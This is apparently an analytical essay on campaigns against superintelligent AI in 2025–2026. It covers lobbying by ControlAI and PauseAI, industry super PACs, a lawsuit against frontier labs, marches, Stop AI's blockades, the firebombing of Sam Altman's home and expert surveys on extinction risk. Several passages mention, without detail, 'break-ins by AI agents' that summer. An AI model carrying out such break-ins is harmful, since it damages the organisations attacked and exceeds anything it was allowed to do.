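The messages do not seem to have won many signatures. lgonza and the co-author estimate that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers brought in between 5 and 10 of the 125 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings won over lawmakers about half the time. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the home page where visitors find the letter-writing tool, credits the supporters "in part" to thousands of messages from the public, which overstates the messages' effect if the estimate is right. But a constituent's email may also help persuade an MP to accept a meeting, or remind one who has signed that voters are paying attention.

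By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. One employee in Canada met about 100 of them in nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, where ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support a campaign there.

### A sympathiser in Brussels

PauseAI's leaders admire briefings but think they leave out what makes politicians act. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes imagine someone from ControlAI briefing a member of the European Parliament. The member is convinced and considers the conversation "interesting, probably true", but she does nothing because acting would mean fighting an industry her government wants to attract, and no voter has written to her about it.

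Da Rui and Fournes give the example of Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP who agreed with them at their February 2026 conference but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants to build a body of voters that politicians can "see and count". Da Rui and Fournes argue that even clumsy letters help when thousands of people send them, because representatives judge such letters by their number and the effort behind them, and the detailed arguments can come from the people who brief lawmakers.

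Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for the theory, since he is only one politician and his request for more public support may have been a polite way to decline. The British record also partly contradicts the theory, because dozens of lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement with hardly any pressure from voters. But Bricmont was talking about action, which is harder for a politician than signing a statement. Among the British campaigns that lgonza and the co-author review, the environmental group Friends of the Earth had the clearest legislative success, and it used both methods. From 2005 onwards, it got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. A motion in Parliament gathered 412 signatures, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. By then most politicians already accepted that the climate was changing, so the campaign did not have to explain the danger from scratch.

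da Rui and Fournes do not claim that public pressure would be enough. They list five conditions for a pause: a public mandate, agreement among elites, willing governments in several major powers, a treaty design that is ready to use, and an organisation able to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI leaves the elites and the treaty design mostly to other groups. A movement that expects to need a crisis will be hard to evaluate in the years before one comes, because the same lack of results would fit both a movement that is getting ready and one that is failing.

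### Industry money and the 2026 elections

The AI industry has been trying to influence the same politicians with far more money. In 2025 technology executives and investors announced Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* put the commitments at over $100 million and said the founders had copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee. By February 2026 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others had given it $50 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). ControlAI says it needs that much for a year's work in all countries. García Martínez cites a combined figure of up to $200 million for two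 committees. These committee figures are commitments and early receipts, so they do not show how much the committees had spent by election day.

There is a similar gap in lobbying. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count quoted by García Martínez, though the companies also lobby on taxes, competition and many other issues. ControlAI's briefings in Congress took up little more than one full-time post. In Britain, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28. The comparison exaggerates ControlAI's isolation because it concentrates on backbenchers, but access to ministers still matters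 because they decide whether a bill gets the time to pass.

Industry figures also attack the campaigners. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has started a super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit working on AI fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. Hickok regretted this because AI's effects on civil rights needed attention. If so, the fight over extinction risk causes some of the distraction that critics blame on talk of extinction.

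Sanders wanted the risk of extinction to be an issue in the congressional elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," the senator told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, six weeks before the vote. The Democrats won, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists the victory among investors' worries because it might slow the building of data centres. But many issues affect a midterm election against a sitting president, and few voters had put AI near the top of their concerns, so the result is weak evidence of how voters viewed a superintelligence ban. The number of winning candidates backed by super PACs is also a poor measure of what the PACs achieved, because a committee that wants friends in Congress has good reason to back likely winners.

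On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data centre industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

The votes were a striking defeat for a rich industry, but they are weak evidence that voters fear extinction. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are reasons to reject a data centre whether or not it runs AI. The votes also took place only where a project had already caused enough anger to reach the ballot. ControlAI does not claim credit for the results, and says it does not support data-centre moratoriums, because they do not deal with superintelligence. The results fit Irreplaceable's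 broader message better, but voters were not asked whether they wanted a national slowdown.

### A lawsuit that quotes the companies

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, which belongs to the Freeze AI coalition, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

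California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, which suits plaintiffs who want a halt more than compensation. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, and the harm these plaintiffs fear most has not happened. A judge may also doubt that a law about business practices authorizes a court to stop a whole field of research.

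The suit has one advantage over asking companies to pause, which is that an order against all five would bind the largest American rivals at once, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying. It would not bind Chinese developers, which would be the companies' obvious objection. The case could also do some harm to the campaigns, which have relied for years on executives who admit that AI is dangerous. A company whose chief executive's warnings are cited in a lawsuit has good reason to ask for fewer of them.

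### What moved the leaders

Three of the people campaigners most want to influence changed their positions in autumn 2026, and all three had other reasons to do so.

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister that summer, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and created a cabinet committee on AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he acted because he had spoken to the government's AI Security Institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and because attackers had recently used what appeared to be AI tools against the Department for Work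 and Pensions. The announcement names no campaign group and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

Burnham had the institute publish its letter, which was more alarming than most government documents. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the institute's two senior officials as "highly uncertain" but believing that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Campaigners had been telling lawmakers much the same for two years, but Burnham acted when the warning came from the government's own testers.

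The campaign may have helped at an earlier stage. In July Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that AI safety had to be part of Britain's G20 presidency, and four months later Burnham promised that it would be. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, though apparently before Burnham took office. But most officials would think of using a G20 presidency to raise a worldwide problem, and by November they had new reasons of their own to do so.

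Burnham gave the campaigners little of substance. The four "guardrails" in the announcement cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. None forbids building superintelligence. Even the binding regulation that ControlAI's statement asks for will have to wait. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports that Parliament's joint committee on human rights also called for an AI law in September. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government did allocate another £500 million to testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

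Donald Trump's position changed less, and mostly in tone. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he conceded to foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" needing careful management, but said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

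None of these remarks credits a campaign. They followed a run of break-ins by AI agents, warnings from company heads and an election season in which data centres had become unpopular, and any of these could have softened the president's language. The condition about China matters more to the campaigns than the change of tone, because a joint agreement could meet it. Trump has not said he wants such an agreement.

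Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the most concrete step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as Burnham's speech, he announced that the company would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and attributed it to the company's own safety needs rather than outside pressure.

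Anthropic, a leading AI company, had thus publicly postponed a major training run without waiting for its rivals. The simple game would not predict this if stopping alone put a company at a disadvantage. One explanation is that Anthropic gave up very little, since it continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects dangerous AI soon, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is only about a twentieth of the six weeks, presumably because researchers can keep improving their methods while the big training run waits.

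That estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions about how much progress comes from research and how much from large training runs. It suggests that a pause on only the largest training runs, as the 2023 letter proposed, might delay progress by much less than its length if companies used the time for research. PauseAI's suggestion of restricting the publication of training methods and MIRI's proposal to limit research itself sound extreme beside a six-week delay, but both groups could cite the forecasters' figure in support.

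## Marches, blockades and the question of violence

PauseAI's leaders want to show politicians voters they can see and count, so the size of its crowds is a fair test of its strategy. The first crowds were tiny. PauseAI started with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Alistair Stewart organised the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. "There were just the two of us," recalls Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026).

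### Counting the marchers

By early 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 the group marched through King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's existing harms. They walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to Downing Street, as Haberler reports in *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026). Two weeks later Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched between the same two places behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

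In the United States, Irreplaceable held its 20 October walkout across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED counted the people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

| Protest | Attendance | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's office, London, 2023 | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| King's Cross, London, February 2026 | About 300 | PauseAI UK |
| | More than 300 | Anadolu |
| | 500 | Pull the Plug |
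| OpenAI's office, San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen | KQED |
| BBC to Downing Street, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 | Mills |
| | Hundreds | Anadolu and Haberler |
| BBC to Downing Street, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds | Mills |

PauseAI UK tries to estimate the largest number of people present at one time, which is lower than the total who join. Miller concedes that the February crowd was too big for anyone to see all at once, so the figure of 300 is very uncertain. If every site of the American walkout had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the national total would have been about 1,200, little more than the highest figure for one march in London. Some of the other rallies may have been much bigger. This comparison excludes Stop the AI Race's marches for a treaty, called for 14 November in four cities, because the announcements give routes and demands but no turnout.

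Miller has written that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubles roughly every seven months. He imagines a march of a million people that would force a prime minister to open negotiations on a global pause. At that rate, growing from 300 people to a million would take nearly 12 doublings, or almost seven years. That would put the march in late 2032, and many campaigners expect superintelligence well before then.

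The November march is a first test of the trend, but the result depends on whose crowd counts one uses. At Miller's rate, 300 marchers in February would become about 730 nine months later, so a November crowd of 1,000 would mean faster growth than he described. If 500 people marched in February, a crowd of 1,000 would mean slower growth, with only one doubling in nine months. A November count of "hundreds" could mean no growth at all.

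The two marches also had different organisers. PauseAI UK says that its supporters and Pull the Plug's came in equal numbers in February, so PauseAI's share might have been nearer 150. Miller thinks this is too low because many people came for both groups. Turnout also depends heavily on how hard the organisers work. Miller says a protest in February 2025 was small because he was busy and put less effort into it. Rising turnout on the chart may therefore reflect more organising as well as more public concern.

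In Miller's scenario, a million people march after a serious AI accident, to which he gives roughly a 30% chance. He does not ask anyone to rely on the seven months, and he expects advances in AI to do more for PauseAI's growth than its own persuasion. A small example came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, Foot reports, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. If that means at least 20,000, the crowd of 1,000 or fewer that marched two months later was at most a twentieth as large.

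Even a million marchers might not be enough. Between 750,000 and two million people, depending on who counted, marched in London in February 2003 against invading Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

Not everyone at a march against AI wants a pause. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the recruiting page for the December march, lists grievances including misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres, and calls for democratic oversight. It doesn't mention extinction, although some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

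### Chained doors and a subpoena

In 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he stopped after 30 days, with no reply from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, because his "body was beginning to shut down". A hunger striker has leverage over a target who fears being blamed for a death, but Amodei apparently felt able to wait.

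Stop AI had spent the previous winter blocking OpenAI's doors in San Francisco. On Saturday 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door, according to trial evidence summarised by the San Francisco District Attorney. The chain probably interrupted little work because it was a weekend. Reichstadter valued the blockades for the attention they brought and for the trial that followed. "We have a right to protect our own lives," he said in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

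The defendants hoped to make the trial about AI itself. In November 2025 a member of the defence team handed Sam Altman a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the defendants, wanted Altman's testimony for a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. A judge quashed the subpoena in December.

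California's courts generally accept the necessity defence only if there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. The second condition is a problem for Stop AI because PauseAI was marching legally and ControlAI was meeting lawmakers. The defendants would have had to argue that no legal alternative could work in time.

In June 2026 a jury found Kaufmyn, 68, guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and the court sentenced her to jail. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that the group had struggled to win support there even as anger about data centres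 grew.

By then Stop AI had lost both its founders. It says that it removed Reichstadter in 2025. In late 2025 the other founder, Sam Kirchner, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, in a dispute during which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared. Its members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports, and the company told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

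### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Someone did attack OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, five months later. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement to a federal court, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. About 80 minutes later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter.

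He was also carrying a three-part document, which Villalobos believes he wrote. The first part advocates killing, and lists the names and addresses of people who appear to run, oversee or invest in AI companies. The second is headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Other things in the writer's life may have played a part, but he evidently connected the attack with the danger that campaigners describe.

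Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence but that one had been "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that it answered with a firm "yes" and that he then stopped posting.

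Both groups say he was never a member, and both condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which is PauseAI's largest single funder, also condemned it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that he had used the international server, not her group's organising channels, and had held no official role. These organisations have a strong interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts fit the documented record. He had been in contact with the movement, and nothing published shows that anyone in it encouraged or helped him.

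Investigators wondered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for an unidentified young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. He also faces two federal charges, one of which carries 5 to 20 years in prison. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for a treatment programme instead of prosecution, but Ward was not seeking that at the time. The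 judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to Rodríguez's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of these groups, thinks the attack should not have surprised anyone. If prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, she told Goldman, some "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" will turn to extreme action without being asked. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that a listener who believes everyone is about to die, and that named executives are causing it, can conclude without prompting that violence is justified.

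Even if a court accepts that the suspect was psychotic, that won't settle the argument. His psychosis may mean he would have fixated on some other threat if he had never heard of AI. But Weiss-Blatt is worried about vulnerable people in particular, and a campaign that tells millions of strangers about the end of the world will reach some of them.

She also points to a 2024 documentary about the movement, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*. Its title resembles Moreno-Gama's message about midnight, but this is weak evidence of a link between them. Since 1947, atomic scientists have used the Doomsday Clock to show how close the world is to disaster, which made the midnight metaphor common long before anyone campaigned against AI.

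Most people who accept the warning do not become violent. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a student who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold, cries about the danger a few times a week, and spends her time handing out leaflets and organising protests. Her case shows that the message can cause real distress even when it leads only to lawful activism. To learn whether it also makes violence more likely, a researcher would have to compare people who heard it with similar people who did not. Attacks are so rare that even a very large study might find none in either group.

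The groups reply that they forbid violence and enforce the rule. PauseAI vets its volunteers, and Stop AI reported its own founder to the police. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent organising gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". The evidence for this is limited, since Moreno-Gama found two groups that offered such an outlet and allegedly attacked anyway. Banning violent talk also has a drawback, because someone who falls silent after a warning is harder to monitor.

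Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against treating people who want regulation or a pause as extremists. He argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. On this view, shutting campaigners out of politics would make attacks more likely. Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, since a frightening message might be most dangerous when the political system ignores it.

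Campaigners can also reply on moral grounds that people should not withhold a true warning because someone might misuse it. Suppose that campaigning lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, far more than isolated attacks resulting from the campaign are likely to take. This defence fails if the danger is imaginary, because the campaign would then cause distress and risk violence for no benefit.

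Someone could use the same arithmetic to justify an attack, by assuming that killing an executive would also lower the risk by one in 100,000. Weiss-Blatt fears that a follower will reason this way. The collective action problem gives campaigners a good answer, because stopping one company would leave its rivals and successors to carry on. An attack would also make it harder to build the trust that a joint pause needs. But a movement's rule against violence should not depend on such estimates, because a person in crisis may estimate badly. PauseAI's prohibition makes no exception for people who think violence would reduce the risk.

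Campaigners can explain the danger without putting it in its most frightening form, giving a date they can't support or presenting particular executives as murderers. Each time, they can also say what lawful action a listener could take. A critic who wants more restraint than that has to show either that the danger is too unlikely to deserve a warning or that even careful warnings lead to violence.

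### Does protest work?

Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI through a positive radical flank effect, like the one Simpson and colleagues found for climate groups. But participants in those experiments read about two clearly separate groups, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and reporters discussed them together after the attack on Altman's home. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began, and had to spend part of that week denying a link to the suspect.

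PauseAI is also an unusual moderate group. Its tactics are mild, but it wants a worldwide halt to a major industry, and most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll preferred something weaker. The contrast with Stop AI might make PauseAI's behaviour look sensible, but not its demand. The comparison also requires the radical group to be fairly well known, and Stop AI, which received scattered press coverage, may never have been.

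The timing of PauseAI UK's growth gives little sign that blockades or violence either helped or hurt it. Its surge of sign-ups followed Coxon's resignation rather than a blockade. The attack on Altman's home came between the group's February and November marches, and the November march was at least comparable in size to the earlier one, so the attack did not ruin the group. PauseAI may still have lost supporters because of the attack, particularly in the United States, and the September news could have hidden the loss.

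Protesters can also appear to succeed when the change they wanted happens for other reasons. In February the London marchers asked company heads to back a pause publicly. Seven months later Amodei, Musk and Altman backed a slowdown, which is close to what the marchers wanted. But that summer's break-ins by AI agents and Coxon's resignation had given the three men other reasons to do so, and nothing suggests that the King's Cross march influenced any of them.

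Protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are a more encouraging precedent for the campaigns. In the late 1990s activists in Britain and France pulled up trial crops, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage for destroying a field of GM maize, after they argued that they were protecting neighbouring land from contamination. The technology came to a halt across much of Europe even though powerful companies backed it and its opponents could not point to a disaster it had caused.

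Two circumstances helped the European protests against genetically modified food. The scandal over BSE, or mad cow disease, had just damaged Europeans' trust in the officials who regulate food. Shoppers could also punish a supermarket by buying ordinary food at much the same price, so companies had a reason to give way before governments did. People who dislike AI can cancel a subscription, but businesses and armies also buy it, and many of them think they would fall behind without it.

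The most important difference is geographical. Europeans wanted to keep GM crops out of their own fields and shops, and they succeeded even though American farmers went on planting them throughout the European halt. A European halt to AI would not protect Europeans from a superintelligence built in California or Shenzhen. The GM campaign therefore shows that protesters can help bring about a regional halt to a technology, but PauseAI needs a worldwide one.

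Pi and colleagues offer evidence on protest against AI itself, though mostly protest over immediate harms. They included only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable institutions, and found that victories were often partial, reversible or narrow. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an institution gives in, because carrying out the change is a separate stage.

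PauseAI UK came closest to this kind of success when it demanded much less than a pause. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. Some months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company might have done so anyway, but the complaint concerned a single commitment that Google could easily meet on its own.

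Employees have leverage that marchers lack, because their company needs their work. Pi and colleagues cite the staff protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The protests ended Google's part in the programme, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors.

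## Whether the alarm goes beyond the evidence

A campaign can draw large crowds and get bills introduced even if it is wrong about the danger. Critics say the extinction campaigns are wrong about it, or at least raise more alarm than the evidence supports. This amplification critique combines three claims that people seldom separate: that campaigners state a higher probability of disaster than experts do, that they state it with more confidence than anyone can justify, and that they win more attention for the danger than it merits.

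### The critics

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote. They likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price called this response "little short of reckless".

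Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but slowly, because organisations take decades to restructure around a new tool. In their view, people will give an AI system power over important matters only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail long before anyone let it run a factory. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may build powerful AI, because they fear that restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few hands. They had argued earlier that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

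Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who had opposed the extinction statement, object to the movement's ideology. In a 2024 paper, they connect leading figures in AI safety to seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority), and trace these to eugenics. They argue that this tradition's promise of utopia and its threat of apocalypse both make building superintelligence seem like the most important thing anyone could do. Silva (2026) develops the argument in *Whose Safety?*, objecting that under this view, harm to a particular group, such as Black people, never counts as existential.

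Officials have been blunter. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, and Trump called the danger a "hoax" the following September. A hoax requires people who know their claims are false. That is hard to believe of the hundreds of researchers who have put a substantial probability on disaster in surveys, since most of them had nothing to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more serious for the campaigns because it would stand even if every campaigner were sincere.

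### What AI researchers have said

Both sides quote an October 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts, the group behind the poll on arguments for AI risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It gave most questions to only some of the participants to keep the questionnaire short. The 1,321 participants who estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

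The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A campaigner can quote the mean and say one in six, the odds in Russian roulette, while a critic can quote the median and say one in twenty. Both would be reporting the survey accurately, but either figure alone hides how much the researchers disagreed.

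Campaign texts differ just as widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, uses the survey and claims a "broad consensus" in the field that misaligned AI poses a significant threat.

| Wording | Probability given | Compared with the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk "should be a global priority" | None | Compatible with almost any answer above zero |
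| The proposed treaty's "broad consensus" | Cites the 38% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | The figure is right, but the other 62% gave less than 10% |
| Evan Hubinger's post, which campaigners quote | Above 10% within a decade | More than twice the median, over a shorter period |
| MIRI's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Near certainty, if anyone builds superintelligence | Far above the typical answer |

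The charge that campaigners go further than the experts fits MIRI but not the open letters, which give no probabilities. It fits some of the people behind the letters better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the risk, including more than 95% from Yudkowsky and more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement. Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's largest known donor, said 10%, and Yoshua Bengio said 20%. Yann LeCun, as eminent a pioneer of the field as Bengio, said less than 0.01%.

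The conditional title of MIRI's book explains only part of the gap between its claim and the researchers' estimates. The book argues that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, while the researchers gave the overall probability of disaster, including futures in which nobody builds it. But a researcher who agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone could give an overall answer of 5% only by thinking there was about a 5% chance of anyone ever building it. As a group, those in the survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so most of them evidently thought that people could survive such machines.

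Some researchers may have given a low answer because they expected governments or companies to act in time. Kestin and Soares tried to rule this out at Harvard by asking people to assume that development continued largely unimpeded. If many researchers in 2023 were counting on restraint, their 5% understates the risk they saw without it, and a politician who cites it as a reason to do nothing has misread it. But the 5% also overstates the probability they gave to "everyone dies", because the survey question counts permanent disempowerment as a disaster even if everybody lives.

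The treaty's claim of a "broad consensus" is defensible only in a weak sense. Grace and colleagues found wide agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority. But 68% of the participants thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Neither "doomer" nor "sceptic" describes the many researchers who expected things to go well but thought there was a real chance of catastrophe.

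### Newer surveys with different questions

The 2023 answers are dated, because the researchers who gave them had used GPT-4 but had never seen an AI agent work alone for a day or break into a company. None of the several newer surveys repeats the 2023 question with a comparable sample, so they can't show whether the median answer has risen.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the largest survey, which a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5%). The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The survey also found that 87% thought the benefits of AI as a whole outweighed or balanced its risks.

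These results are evidence against the claim that AI researchers worry a lot about extinction. They do not show that researchers think extinction is impossible or very unlikely, since a person can give it a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. The question resembles one that asks voters for their top issues, and in the public polls a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among theirs. The team also put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, with another 4%, although most campaigners expect extinction to result from loss of control.

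The team nevertheless announced its findings under the heading *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey cannot support that claim, so the team overstated its own findings while criticizing exaggeration.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. This is a fair warning. Their claim that the survey's numerical questions shed little light on diversity or uncertainty among researchers is less convincing, because answers ranging from 0% to 70% clearly show disagreement. A better complaint is that people leave out this range when they quote only the median.

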